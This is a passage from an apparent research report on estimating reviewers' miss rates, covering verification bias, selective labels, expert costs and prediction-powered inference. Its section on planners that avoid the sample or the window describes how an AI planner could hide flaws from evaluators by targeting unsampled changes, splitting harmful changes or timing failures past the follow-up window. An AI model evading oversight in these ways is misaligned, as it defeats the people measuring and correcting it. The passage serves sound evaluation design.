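Another case at Anthropic shows how knowledge of a failure can influence a replay. A bug had passed several human and automated code reviews and automated tests, and engineers needed more than a week to confirm its cause. They then had two of the company's models review the faulty pull requests again. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the code repositories needed for complete context, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. The engineers knew which repositories to supply because they already knew the cause. The test shows that Opus 4.7 could recognise the bug given the right repositories,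 but in an ordinary review somebody must choose them before anyone knows about the bug. Anthropic responded by adding support for extra repositories to its review tool.

A fairer replay would give the AI reviewer the same kind of material for every change and mix in harmless changes from the same period. Someone who doesn't know about the incidents could then compare each comment with a written description of the defect.

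### When the outcome is misleading

A plan to move a database without a backup is flawed even if the move succeeds, and a sound plan can fail because of a power cut. Suppose that in the illustrative case half of the 20 misses never cause a failure, and 1% of the 855 sound approvals fail for unrelated reasons. The evaluator then sees about 19 failures, 10 from flaws and about 9 from unrelated causes. This total is close to the 20 misses only because the two errors nearly cancel. Carefully tracing each failure to its cause would remove the unrelated ones and leave 10, half the true number of misses.

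The correction for experts' errors also applies here, with the detection rate replaced by the chance that a flaw leads to a failure. To estimate that chance, the evaluator could ask experts to judge a random sample of the approvals that went through the whole window without trouble. If the evaluator estimates from the sample that about 10 of the roughly 856 such approvals were flawed, they can add these to the 10 traced failures. The estimate would be rough because such flaws are rare.

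Later repairs also hide misses. A developer may rewrite a faulty section for some other reason before it does any damage, or the next screening may catch a tumour that the last one missed. The log should therefore record why people replaced or withdrew an item, so that the evaluator can also count flaws that were repaired before they caused a failure.

Tracing can go wrong when a failure has several causes. An outage may require both a faulty change and a disabled alarm, and investigators who know the outcome tend to blame whichever cause looks obvious in hindsight. A rule written beforehand helps, such as counting a change as a miss only if its flaw would have justified rejecting it at the time of the review, had the reviewer noticed it.

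Some harms are too spread out to trace to a particular approval. Duplicated or confusing code, for example, may make every later change a little slower without causing any single identifiable failure. Counting failures will miss this harm. Experts can look for it in individual items, and a randomised comparison such as MASAI's can detect it across a whole group if the evaluator measures a suitable outcome, such as how long later changes take.

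### Early proxies

Evaluators who can't wait for the final outcome often use a *proxy*, an earlier event that they expect to predict it. In the MASAI trial, the proxy was the number of cancers found at screening. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women showed 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* position paper gives the full-trial figures as 6.4 and 5.0, a 29% increase with AI support.

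The proxy pointed in the same direction as the later result but suggested a much larger effect. Screening with AI support found about 74 more cancers but led to only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers would presumably not have surfaced within two years. The next screening might have caught some, and others might never have caused harm. The position paper argues that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit from finding them early. That benefit would have to appear after the two-year window. The extra detections also account for most of the difference in sensitivity between the two groups.

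Interval cancers are themselves a proxy for deaths from breast cancer, and may not predict them reliably. In a Welsh study that Houssami and Hunter cite, ten-year survival was 81.6% for women whose cancer was found at screening, 77.5% for those with true interval cancers and 55% for those with missed ones. If this pattern holds elsewhere, two programmes with equal numbers of interval cancers could have quite different death rates. But Moshina and colleagues cite studies in which true interval cancers had less favourable tissue characteristics than missed ones, so it is unclear which kind matters more.

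A proxy is most likely to mislead when a change in the planner or reviewer affects the early event without affecting the final one. In the illustrative case, 8 of the 20 eventual failures (40%) surface within six months and the other 12 surface later. If a new planner runs extra tests before submitting its work, and these prevent six of the early failures but none of the late ones, 14 failures will remain. After six months the evaluator will see two failures, divide by 40%, and report an expected total of five instead of 14.

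Comparing the proxy with the final outcome in older batches would not reveal this problem, because the old planner did not run those tests. The evaluator has to follow at least some of the new planner's approvals to the end of the window before relying on the early count.

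## Selection biases in which approvals get a verdict

Evaluators rarely have a second verdict on every item, and the items that get one often differ from the rest. Rejections are few and look suspicious, so an evaluator may have experts check all of them but only a small part of the approvals. In the illustrative case, suppose the experts judge all 125 rejections and find 80 flawed, then judge 88 randomly chosen approvals and find 2 flawed. An evaluator who pools these verdicts counts 82 flawed items, 2 of which the reviewer approved, and calculates a miss rate of 2/82, or 2.4%, when the true rate is 20%.

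The pool is misleading because it contains every rejection but only a tenth of the approvals. Each flawed approval in the sample represents about ten among all approvals (875/88), so the 2 flawed approvals imply about 20 misses. The miss rate is then 20/(20 + 80), or 20%. Pooling also overstates how often the reviewer rejects sound items. Of the 131 sound items in the pool, 45 are rejections (34%), but the true rate is 5%. The flawed share of approvals (2/88, or 2.3%) is unaffected because it depends only on the approvals.

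The estimate of 20% is still imprecise, since it rests on two flawed approvals. Its 95% interval runs from about 3% to 47%.

### The Begg–Greenes correction

Medical researchers call this problem *verification bias*. The definitive test for a disease is often expensive or invasive, so doctors order it mainly for patients with a positive result on a simpler test. Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. In the terms used here, let *A* be the number of approvals and *a* the flawed share of those that experts checked, and let *R* and *r* be the same figures for rejections. Then

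miss rate = *Aa* / (*Aa* + *Rr*).

*Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2022) applies the correction to a heart scan for coronary artery disease. A negative scan corresponds to an approval, and a patient with the disease to a flawed item. Only 471 of the 2,688 patients had the definitive test, an invasive examination of the arteries called an angiogram.

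| | Positive scan | Negative scan |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,423 | 1,265 |
| Patients who had an angiogram | 427 | 44 |
| Patients whose angiogram showed the disease | 195 | 5 |
| Estimated number with the disease among all patients | 650 | 144 |

Among only the patients who had an angiogram, the scan appears to miss 5 of 200 cases, or 2.5%. The corrected miss rate is 144/(650 + 144), or 18.1%. All 144 estimated misses are extrapolated from five patients, so the 95% interval is wide, from 7% to 32%.

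The correction assumes that, among items with the same reviewer verdict, the choice of what to check does not depend on whether the item is flawed. If the choice depends on a recorded feature, such as a patient's age, the evaluator can apply the correction separately to each group and add up the results, so the assumption has to hold only within each group. When Arifin and Yusof accounted for whether patients were 60 or older, the miss rate fell slightly, to 16.0%.

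The recorded data can't show whether the assumption is true, because they don't include verdicts on the unchecked items. Arifin and Yusof also fitted a model that lets the chance of an angiogram depend on the disease itself, which gave a miss rate of 28.8%. Its estimates imply that patients with the disease were less likely to have an angiogram than other patients with the same scan result. One would expect the opposite if doctors chose patients they suspected had the disease, so the higher figure isn't necessarily closer to the truth.

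### Making the assumption true by design

An evaluator who chooses the sample can make the assumption true by choosing at random. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for algorithms that search electronic health records (EHRs) for patients with a particular condition. Clinicians read the charts of every patient the algorithm flags and of a random sample of the rest. The evaluator then weights the sampled patients using the known sampling fraction and does not have to model how doctors choose whom to test.

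Tang and colleagues tested the method in simulations with algorithms designed to miss about 10% or 20% of cases. Without weighting, the estimated miss rate was 12.9 percentage points too low on average, so it left out most of the misses. With weighting, the average error was about half a percentage point.

They also tried it on 3,336 real breast cancer patients, using an algorithm that looks for signs that the cancer has returned. Clinicians had read every chart, so the researchers could draw repeated samples and compare the estimates with the algorithm's true miss rate, which was 37% for recurrences within three years. Samples of 125 unflagged patients gave an average estimate close to this, but individual estimates mostly fell between 13% and 55%. Random selection removed nearly all of the bias, but the margin of error was wide because a typical sample contained only about two missed recurrences.

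The method assumes that the clinicians' reading is always correct and that the random selection is carried out as planned. In another simulation, Tang and colleagues made the odds of checking a missed case 1.2 times those of checking a correctly cleared patient. Even this small departure biased the estimates and made the 95% intervals include the true miss rate less often.

### Checks that follow a complaint

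Organisations usually re-examine an approval because somebody has complained or become suspicious. Flawed approvals attract more complaints, so they are over-represented among the approvals re-examined, and treating these as a random sample inflates the estimated miss rate.

In the illustrative case, suppose the evaluator's 88 checked approvals all followed complaints, and flawed approvals are five times as likely as sound ones to draw a complaint. The experts will find about 9 flaws instead of 2. Scaling up to 875 approvals gives about 90 misses and a miss rate of 53%.

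An evaluator who knew the factor of five could divide it out and estimate the miss rate at about 20%. In practice nobody knows the factor, but the evaluator can try a range of values. Arifin and Yusof describe a method of this kind, which Zhou published in 1993. If flawed approvals are between two and ten times as likely to draw a complaint as sound ones, the miss rate is between 11% and 37%, before allowing for sampling error.

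Recording the complaints and also sampling the other approvals is better. Suppose that 75 approvals drew complaints and 12 of those are flawed, while the other 800 contain 8 flaws. The experts check all 75 and a random 100 of the 800, and find one flaw in that sample. Weighted by 8, that flaw brings the estimated total to 20. If the experts had checked only approvals with complaints, no weighting could have revealed the 8 misses that nobody complained about.

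Published examples of errors that reviewers missed can have the same bias. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that OSVerify, an AI tool for checking proofs, examined eleven preprints in which OpenAI claimed progress on central mathematical problems.

The tool found a nontrivial mistake in all eleven proofs. The 2026 paper adds that OpenAI's internal review had overlooked these mistakes, that experts confirmed them, and that the main conclusions survived revision. This suggests that the internal review missed a lot, but the eleven-out-of-eleven rate can't be applied to OpenAI's other proofs, because prominent claims attract extra scrutiny and a list of case studies may leave out papers in which the tool found nothing.

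In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) used disclosed errors more cautiously. They tested AI checkers on 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later announced a correction, with 109 known errors in all. Even after eight attempts per paper, the checkers missed roughly 40% of the errors. The checkers also raised several other objections per paper, and Barkallah and colleagues point out that some of these may be real errors that were never disclosed. The test can estimate how often a checker finds the kind of error that authors notice and admit, but not how many mathematics papers are flawed, because every paper was chosen for having an error.

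Randomly sampling all approvals removes the bias introduced by complaints, because an approval nobody has questioned is as likely to be chosen as any other. The biases described below remain even in a random sample.

### Different kinds of verdict for different items

An evaluator with a verdict on every item can still get the miss rate wrong if the verdicts on approvals and rejections come from different sources. Suppose that in the illustrative case experts judge all 125 rejections and correctly find 80 flawed. The evaluator follows all 875 approvals for a year, but only 10 of the 20 misses cause a failure in that time. The calculated miss rate is 10/(10 + 80), or 11%, instead of the true 20%, because the experts found all the flawed items among the rejections but the failures revealed only half of those among the approvals.

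Waiting for failures in a random sample of the approvals would give the same biased answer on average. To correct the bias, experts need to judge the sample by the standard used for the rejections.

Sometimes this isn't possible, because the better kind of verdict exists for only some items. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' outcomes doctors can observe. The researchers use the observed outcome where there is one, rely on experts' judgements of what would have happened to the other patients, and evaluate the two groups separately. An evaluator who combined the groups into one figure could mistake a difference between the two kinds of verdict for a difference between the patients.

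The timing of verdicts can cause a similar problem. A failure settles an approval's status at once, but an approval without a failure must complete the follow-up window before it counts as sound. Suppose 400 approvals have completed a one-year window, with 9 failures, and 475 newer ones have had 4 failures so far. If the evaluator counts every settled approval, the failure rate is 13/404, or 3.2%. Among the 400 older approvals alone, it is 9/400, or 2.3%. The evaluator should leave out the newer batch entirely, including its failures, or use a method designed for unfinished follow-up.

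In Tang and colleagues' breast cancer data, the five-year group includes patients whose cancer returned within five years, but it includes patients without a recurrence only if their records covered the full five years. The resulting recurrence rate of 9.5% (156 of 1,649 patients) is therefore probably too high. Dividing the 156 recurrences by all 3,336 patients gives 4.7%, which is probably too low because some patients' records end early. This bias does not undermine their test of the sampling method, which only needed patients whose status was known.

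### Leaving out disputed items

Experts will disagree about some items, and an evaluator may be tempted to keep only the items with a clear verdict. Subtle flaws are likely to cause disagreement, so dropping the others tends to remove the misses that are hardest to detect.

For example, suppose two experts judge all 875 approvals in the illustrative case. Both reject 8 of the 20 misses and disagree about the other 12. They also disagree about 30 sound approvals and both accept the remaining 825. After dropping the 42 disputed approvals, the evaluator finds 8 flawed in 833, or 1.0%, less than half the true share of 2.3%. Random sampling would not prevent this bias, because the evaluator drops the disputed approvals after sampling. If the evaluator keeps them, the flawed share ranges from 0.9% if all 42 are sound to 5.7% if all are flawed. A third expert could narrow that range by examining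 only those 42.

Barkallah and colleagues dropped disputed items when they turned the referee reports from First Proof's second round into a test for AI proof checkers. They started with the 39 solutions by four AI systems. On the advice of First Proof's organisers, they removed all the solutions from one unnamed system because each of its proofs contained many errors. They then kept a solution only if every referee had rated it essentially flawless or every referee had asked for major revisions, a category that presumably includes rejections. This left 16 solutions, 13 flawed and 3 correct.

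As Barkallah and colleagues state it, this rule also excludes solutions whose correctness was not in dispute, including two solutions to the same problem in computability theory. Abouzaid and colleagues report that one referee found the first solution essentially flawless, while the other accepted the mathematics but asked for minor revisions, essentially to the writing. All three referees of the second solution asked for minor revisions because of missing citations.

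The exclusions changed the mix of solutions. First Proof's editors passed 17 of the 39 solutions (44%), but only 3 of the 16 in the test (19%) are correct. That is too few to measure false alarms well. Even if a checker accepted all three, its true rate of rejecting correct proofs could be as high as 63%, by the same 95% limit used earlier for samples without flaws.

In a single run, Barkallah and colleagues' checker found 66% of the errors the referees had identified, compared with 54% for a simpler method. These figures are for proofs on which the experts agreed, and the checker might do worse on disputed proofs, where the errors are probably less obvious. The effect of removing the fourth system is harder to predict, because a proof with many errors is easy to reject but gives a checker more errors to find.

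The referees' list of 24 errors may also be incomplete, because a referee who has found a fatal error has little reason to look for more. Barkallah and colleagues count any objection that matches none of the 24 as a false alarm, so some of the objections they count this way may identify real errors that no referee wrote down.

First Proof itself kept the disputed solutions, and its editors settled on one verdict for each. In the third round, according to Jiang and colleagues, a solution passed if its referees' average score for correctness was at least 0.5. A solution that got a 1 from one referee and a 0 from another would pass. Averaging keeps every solution in the count but can hide serious disagreement, so the evaluator should also keep the individual scores.

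Even a count that includes every disputed solution covers only the problems First Proof selected. The organisers first tried candidate problems on several AI models. None of those models solved any of the ten problems finally used, and the organisers dropped another candidate because a model immediately reduced it to a known result. AI systems would probably have failed less often on unscreened problems.

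### Outcomes that exist only for approved items

Rejected items have no delayed outcomes, which researchers call the *selective labels* problem. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised it for machine learning in 2017, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes it as closely related to verification bias. In verification bias, a doctor could have ordered the definitive test for the patients who didn't get it, but no outcome exists for a rejected plan.

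When a judge decides whether to release a defendant on bail before trial, the court can observe whether the defendant reoffends only if the judge releases them, as *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) explains. Lending has the same structure, because a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests of lending algorithms on approved applicants misrepresent the algorithms' accuracy for all applicants. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the general difficulty that the data for evaluating a new decision system come from the system it is meant to improve.

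The missing outcomes are those of rejected items, so sampling approvals at random does not supply them. Approving a few randomly chosen rejected items would supply some, but this is acceptable only where a flawed item can do little harm. Otherwise, the evaluator has to rely on experts' verdicts or on differences between reviewers.

### Comparing strict and lenient reviewers

Some judges release more defendants than others, and Lakkaraju and colleagues used this difference to avoid guessing every missing outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues also compared bail judges with an algorithm in a 2018 study.

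In an invented example, a court randomly assigns 100 defendants to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 reoffend or fail to appear in court. The strict judge releases 70, of whom 12 do. To test an algorithm, researchers have it rank the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by risk and hypothetically detain the riskiest 20. That leaves 70 released, the same number as for the strict judge. If 8 of these 70 had reoffended or failed to appear, the algorithm's choices would have led to fewer failures than the strict judge's. The researchers can count these failures because the lenient judge actually released all 90 defendants.

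But the result partly reflects the lenient judge's own decisions. That judge had already detained 10 defendants, perhaps because of something in the courtroom that the algorithm had no record of. The comparison also doesn't work for an algorithm that would release more people than the most lenient judge.

The same idea can reveal some of a reviewer's wrongful rejections. Suppose a company randomly assigns 1,000 items to the reviewer in our example and 1,000 similar items to a more lenient one, then learns which approvals were flawed.

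| Illustrative figures | Strict reviewer | Lenient reviewer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 875 | 925 | 50 |
| Flawed approvals | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Sound approvals | 855 | 885 | 30 |

The lenient reviewer approved 50 more items, of which 30 were sound. If the lenient reviewer would approve everything the strict one approves, about 60% of the strict reviewer's extra rejections were mistakes. The outcomes don't cover the 75 items that the lenient reviewer also rejected, and the 60% figure can't be extended to them because items that even a lenient reviewer rejects are probably flawed more often.

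*Leniency Designs* (2025), a guide to studies of this kind, sets out two main conditions. Cases must reach decision-makers at random, and the choice of decision-maker must affect the outcome only through the decision. Code review could easily violate both. Managers often send risky changes to their most careful reviewer, and some reviewers suggest improvements that prevent later failures.

The guide also warns that measures of leniency are noisy when many people each decide only a few cases. A reviewer who happens to receive ten good items will look lenient. This noise can bias the results because each decision counts towards the measured leniency of the reviewer who made it. The guide recommends an estimator that, for each case, measures the reviewer's leniency from their other cases.

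When decision-makers use information that is missing from the records, even a careful analysis may produce only a range rather than a single estimate. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives such ranges. It gives single estimates only under the stronger assumptions that the decision does not depend on the outcome once the recorded features are taken into account, and that every kind of case has some chance of approval. The second assumption fails if, for example, every reviewer rejects any plan that deletes backups.

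### Planners that avoid the sample or the window

All the biases so far can arise without anyone trying to mislead the evaluator. A planner could also produce flaws where the evaluator doesn't look, even without intending to, because training that penalises the flaws an evaluator finds may favour the ones it misses. The figures below are hypothetical.

If the evaluator always checks the ten largest changes each week, a planner can avoid detection by putting flaws only in smaller changes. Random selection after approval prevents this. The estimated share of flawed approvals will then be right on average, but the sample may still miss a rare and serious flaw. If only one of 875 approvals is flawed, a random sample of 200 has a 23% chance of including it.

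A planner could also split a harmful change into five smaller changes that each look sound and get approved. Experts who judge sampled approvals separately may pass all five. Random sampling helps here only if the evaluator samples whole projects or sequences of related changes.

When an evaluator relies on delayed outcomes, a planner can also escape detection by timing failures to occur after the follow-up window ends. Suppose the window is one year and 15 of the 20 misses cause no failure until the second year. The evaluator will find only the other 5 and report a flawed share of 0.6%. Drawing the items at random doesn't help if the evaluator stops watching all of them after a year. Randomly varying the length of the window and keeping it secret makes it harder for a planner to time a failure just after the end. Experts could also find such a flaw at the time of approval if it is visible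 in the item itself.

Flaws can surface late even when a planner hasn't adapted to the evaluation window. Of the 216 breast cancer recurrences in Tang and colleagues' records, the three-year analysis included only 108 and the five-year analysis 156. An evaluator with data only from short windows can't tell ordinary delay from adaptation by the planner.

The hardest case is a domain with no qualified experts. Suppose 100 of the 875 approvals are in such a domain and contain 10 of the 20 misses. If the evaluator replaces each unjudgeable item in the sample with one that the experts can judge, the estimate will be about 10/775, or 1.3%. This estimate covers only the other 775 approvals, however large the sample is. Sandwiching experiments avoid this by using tasks that experts can judge, so their results may not carry over to tasks that experts can't.

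The evaluator should therefore keep unjudgeable items in the count as unknown. If the experts find all 10 misses among the other approvals, the flawed share of all 875 lies between 1.1% and 12.6%. Most of that range comes from items that nobody can judge, so more sampling won't narrow it. If the planner submits more such work, the range will widen, even if the flawed share of the items that experts can judge stays the same.

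## What the method costs

Larger samples, extra judges and third opinions all use expert time, which is usually the largest expense in counting misses. Waiting for outcomes uses less expert time, but the missed flaws cause harm in the meantime.

### The price of expert verdicts

The expert route costs

items × judges per item × hours per item × hourly rate + recruitment and training + settling disagreements.

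Suppose a team wants to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of its approvals are flawed. By the rule of three, experts have to re-judge about 3,000 approvals and find no flaws. If each review takes, say, four hours at $150 an hour, using one expert per approval costs $1.8 million.

Spending that money may not produce a sample with no flaws, even if the true flawed share is below the limit. If the share is 0.05%, half the limit, a sample of 3,000 has only a 22% chance of containing no flaws. For an 80% chance, the share would have to be about 0.007%.

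Disagreements between experts raise the cost. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark in which professionals from 44 occupations compared pieces of work without knowing who had produced them. Two experts agreed 71% of the time. If two experts read each of the 3,000 approvals and disagreed on 29% of them, with a third settling those cases, the cost would rise to $4.1 million. Experts would probably disagree less often about approvals that are nearly all sound.

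Reported prices vary widely. For *GDPval*, experts took 109 minutes on average to assess a piece of work by an AI model. OpenAI valued this time at $86, using median wages for each occupation, but notes that such experienced people probably cost more. At $86 each, 3,000 reviews would cost $258,000. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts the cost of having teaching assistants grade 459 exams at about $3,500 (16 people working five hours at $44 an hour), or under $8 an exam. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026) reports paying 15 experts in photography and image quality about $10 an hour to annotate images. The total still came to about $15,000, partly because at least three more experts reviewed every annotation.

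Spending fewer hours on each item saves money but can make the verdicts worse. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations, warns that graders with too little time may give superficial or inconsistent grades.

Finding the experts also takes work. OpenAI required a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz, and First Proof needed several rounds of invitations to find three referees for each problem. Even people with an interest in the answer may not reply. Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026), in *ProofCouncil*, describe a harness that First Proof tested in its second round. They also ran it on 30 open problems from mathematicians and sent each solution to the person who had posed the problem. They had received only 21 responses when they published.

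### Judging can cost more than producing

In First Proof's second round, ProofCouncil cost about $350 per problem in model fees, and a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro cost about $12. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the most expensive harness averaged about $480. The 39 solutions cost about $9,100 in total, or $234 each.

The 30 referees received "modest research funding", but Abouzaid and colleagues don't give the amount. If each referee had worked eight hours on each of the meeting's two days at the illustrative rate of $150 an hour, judging would have cost $72,000. That is about $1,850 per solution, eight times the average cost of producing one.

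The gap has since widened for some systems. Jiang and colleagues put the cost of ten problems in the third round at $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for single calls to GPT-6 Astra. That round again needed about 30 referees.

The difference was larger still in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026), an experiment on AI-assisted social science. An AI system carried out 280 research projects for $0.80 to $1.50 each, or at most $420 in total. Three PhD-level experts judged every project, and their 840 assessments would have cost over $70,000 at the *GDPval* average of $86 each.

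In *GDPval*, review and rework also remove most of the savings from using AI. Having a professional do the tasks cost 474 times as much as GPT-5's model fees. But if an expert reviews each result and redoes the task whenever the AI's version isn't better than a professional's, the work costs only about 15% less than without AI. A team that can afford its reviewer may therefore be able to afford a much slower expert only for a small sample.

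### The price of waiting

An evaluator who relies on delayed outcomes pays to trace each failure, and the failures harm people. Much of this harm would occur even without the measurement. Choosing outcomes over experts adds the harm that experts could have prevented by judging the reviewer's approvals before the approved work was used.

In the illustrative case, 2.3% of approvals are flawed. If half of the flaws cause a failure, an expert who catches every flaw prevents about 1.1 failures per 100 approvals checked. At $600 each, the checks pay for themselves when a failure costs more than about $52,500, even if the evaluator places no value on the measurement. If only 0.1% of approvals are flawed, the break-even point is $1.2 million per failure.

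An average cost per failure can hide the worst cases. When experts looked again at the tasks where GPT-5's work had lost to a professional's, they rated about 3% of these failures as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. Patwardhan and colleagues leave the cost of such mistakes out of their savings estimates. Suppose 3% of failures cost $1 million each and the others $1,000 each. The catastrophic ones would account for 97% of the harm, but a batch of ten failures would have a 74% chance of containing none. An estimate of the harm based on one such batch would usually be far too low.

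The reviewer keeps approving flawed items while the team waits for outcomes. If the 1,000 illustrative items are one month's work, the reviewer will approve another 240 flawed items during the one-year follow-up of the first month's approvals. By the end of that year, the team may also have replaced the planner or the reviewer. First Proof, for example, tested GPT-5.5 Pro in its second round and GPT-6 Astra about four months later.

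Expert studies can go out of date. *EuroExec* (2026), which compares AI models with experts on executive decisions, notes that adding newer models becomes harder as the organisation loses access to the original experts. A new panel would give different numbers, so the evaluator might have to repeat the whole study.

### Two-stage checking

To direct expert time, a cheap judge, usually an AI model, can read every approval and flag those that may be mistakes. Experts then judge all the flagged approvals and a random sample of the rest, and the evaluator weights the sampled approvals as in stratified sampling.

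Suppose the cheap judge in the illustrative case flags 14 of the 20 misses and 61 of the 855 sound approvals. Experts judge all 75 flagged items and a sample of 125 from the other 800. Each miss they find in the sample counts as 6.4 misses (800/125). An evaluator who skipped the sample would report only 14 of the 20 misses.

The experts still give 200 verdicts, but the estimate has a standard error (its typical sampling error) of about 6 misses, compared with 8 for a simple random sample of 200. A simple random sample would need about 330 items to be equally accurate, so the cheap judge saves about 130 expert verdicts, or $78,000 at $600 each.

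The saving depends on the cheap judge detecting flaws that the reviewer missed. If it flagged 75 sound approvals and no misses, the standard error would rise to about 10, higher than it would be without the cheap judge.

Cheap models can be fairly good judges. Grayzel's *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* compared three inexpensive models with two leading ones on 200 proofs. The cheap models agreed with human pass-or-fail verdicts about as often as the leading ones did, at as little as one-hundredth of the cost. However, the judges had a correct proof and a grading guide for each problem, which an evaluator seldom has for ordinary approvals. ProofCouncil's own checker, a stronger and more expensive model without a reference proof, accepted one proof that First Proof's referees rejected and repeatedly rejected another that they passed.

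*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) uses a similar division of labour to label a whole data set with few errors. It sends experts the items on which a model is uncertain and keeps the model's labels for the rest. Using GPT-4o alone saved about 14% of the cost of expert labels, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone saved about 8%, and choosing between the two for each item saved about 42%. These savings exclude the cost of the models' labels. To count misses, experts would also have to label a sample of the items on which the models were confident, since the models could be wrong about those too.

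When experts can't judge every item in any group, the evaluator has to divide their time between groups. For a fixed budget, the most accurate estimate comes from making the number of draws from each group proportional to

*N* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) / √*c*,

where *N* is the number of approvals in the group, *p* is its flawed share and *c* is the cost of judging one item. Statisticians call this *Neyman allocation* when the costs are equal.

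The earlier stratified sampling example had 125 live-data approvals, 12% of them flawed, and 750 routine approvals, 0.67% of them flawed. If each review costs the same, the formula gives the groups weights of about 41 and 61, so 80 of 200 draws should come from the live-data group and 120 from the routine group. The routine group gets more draws because it is six times as large. The standard error is then 5.8 misses, compared with 6.0 for an even split and 7.8 for draws in proportion to group size. Since the even split is almost as precise, a rough guess at the flawed shares, perhaps from an earlier batch, is usually good enough.

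If live-data changes cost four times as much to judge, the square root of *c* doubles, and the live-data group should get about a quarter of the draws instead of two fifths.

### Stopping early

If a team only needs to know whether a reviewer is good enough, experts can judge approvals one at a time and stop when the answer is clear. The evaluator has to set the stopping rule beforehand, because an evaluator who keeps trying again after bad results will eventually get a good one. If 0.1% of approvals are flawed, a sample of 3,000 has a 5% chance of containing no flawed approvals, but the chance that at least one of two such samples contains none is almost 10%.

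Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, from the 1940s, avoids this problem. The evaluator chooses an acceptable share of flawed approvals, say 1%, and an unacceptable one, say 5%. After each verdict, the evaluator calculates how many times more likely the results so far would be at 5% than at 1%. A flawed approval multiplies this ratio by 5 (0.05/0.01), and a sound one by about 0.96 (0.95/0.99). The team accepts the reviewer if the ratio falls to 1/19 and rejects the reviewer if it reaches 19. These limits keep the chance of each kind of wrong decision at about 5%.

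With these settings, 72 sound approvals in a row are enough to accept the reviewer, and three flaws among the first 48 are enough to reject it. On average, the experts judge about 110 approvals if the true share of flawed approvals is 1% and about 80 if it is 5%. A fixed-size sample would need about 180 for the same protection. The test takes longer when the true share lies between 1% and 5%. The raw flawed share when the test stops is a biased estimate, so a team that needs to estimate the true share should use a method that accounts for early stopping.

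Early stopping saves money for the team that wants to show a flawed share below 0.1%, but only when the reviewer fails. If the plan allows no flaws, the experts can stop at the first confirmed one. With a true share of 0.5%, that takes 200 approvals on average and costs $120,000. Testing a reviewer that passes still costs the full $1.8 million.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023, combines a few expert verdicts with many cheap ones. An AI model judges every approval, and experts judge a random sample. The evaluator uses the sample to find out how far the model's count is off, then corrects the model's count for the other approvals. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general formula, which for flawed approvals becomes

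estimated flawed share = *λG* + (*e* − *λg*).

Here *G* is the share that the model flags among approvals the experts have not judged, *e* is the share of their sample that the experts reject, and *g* is the share of that sample that the model flags. The evaluator chooses *λ*, which sets how much the model's verdicts count. When *λ* is zero, the formula uses only the experts' verdicts.

Suppose a reviewer has approved 10,000 items. Experts judge 200 of them and reject 40 (20%). The model flags 46 of the 200 (23%), including 34 of the 40 the experts rejected, and 24% of the other 9,800.

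| *λ* | Calculation (illustrative) | Estimated flawed share | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20.0% | ±5.5 points |
| 1 | 24% + (20% − 23%) | 21.0% | ±4.2 points |
| 0.7 | 16.8% + (20% − 16.1%) | 20.7% | ±3.8 points |

With *λ* at 0.7, the estimate is about as precise as 430 expert verdicts would be without the model. For any fixed *λ*, the estimate is right on average even if the model is biased. If the model flags too many sound approvals, it will tend to do so in the experts' sample too, and the term in brackets subtracts the excess. The formula can't correct the experts' errors, because it assumes their verdicts are correct.

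The more closely the model's verdicts track the experts', the fewer expert verdicts are needed. With plenty of model verdicts and the best *λ*, the number needed falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between the model's verdicts and the experts'. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives sample-size formulas for a limited pool of model verdicts. These formulas reduce to the ordinary ones when the model's verdicts carry no information about the experts'.

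A model can agree with people fairly often even when its verdicts correlate only weakly with theirs. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged which of two AI responses was better and agreed with people 68% of the time, but the correlation was only 0.18. A correlation that weak would reduce the number of human verdicts needed by about 3%.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, as may happen with the newest planners, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of expert verdicts needed by more than half. The reductions in the paper's experiments were smaller still.

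Correcting the estimate with cheap verdicts helps less when flaws are rare. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which studies a related correction, finds the largest advantage over human-only evaluation when the rate being estimated is near 50%. In the running example, four in five of the cheap judge's flags are wrong. With the best *λ*, its verdicts would make 200 expert verdicts worth about 220. The two-stage design made them worth about 330 with the same judge. When flaws are this rare, cheap verdicts help more with choosing what experts read than with adjusting the result afterwards.

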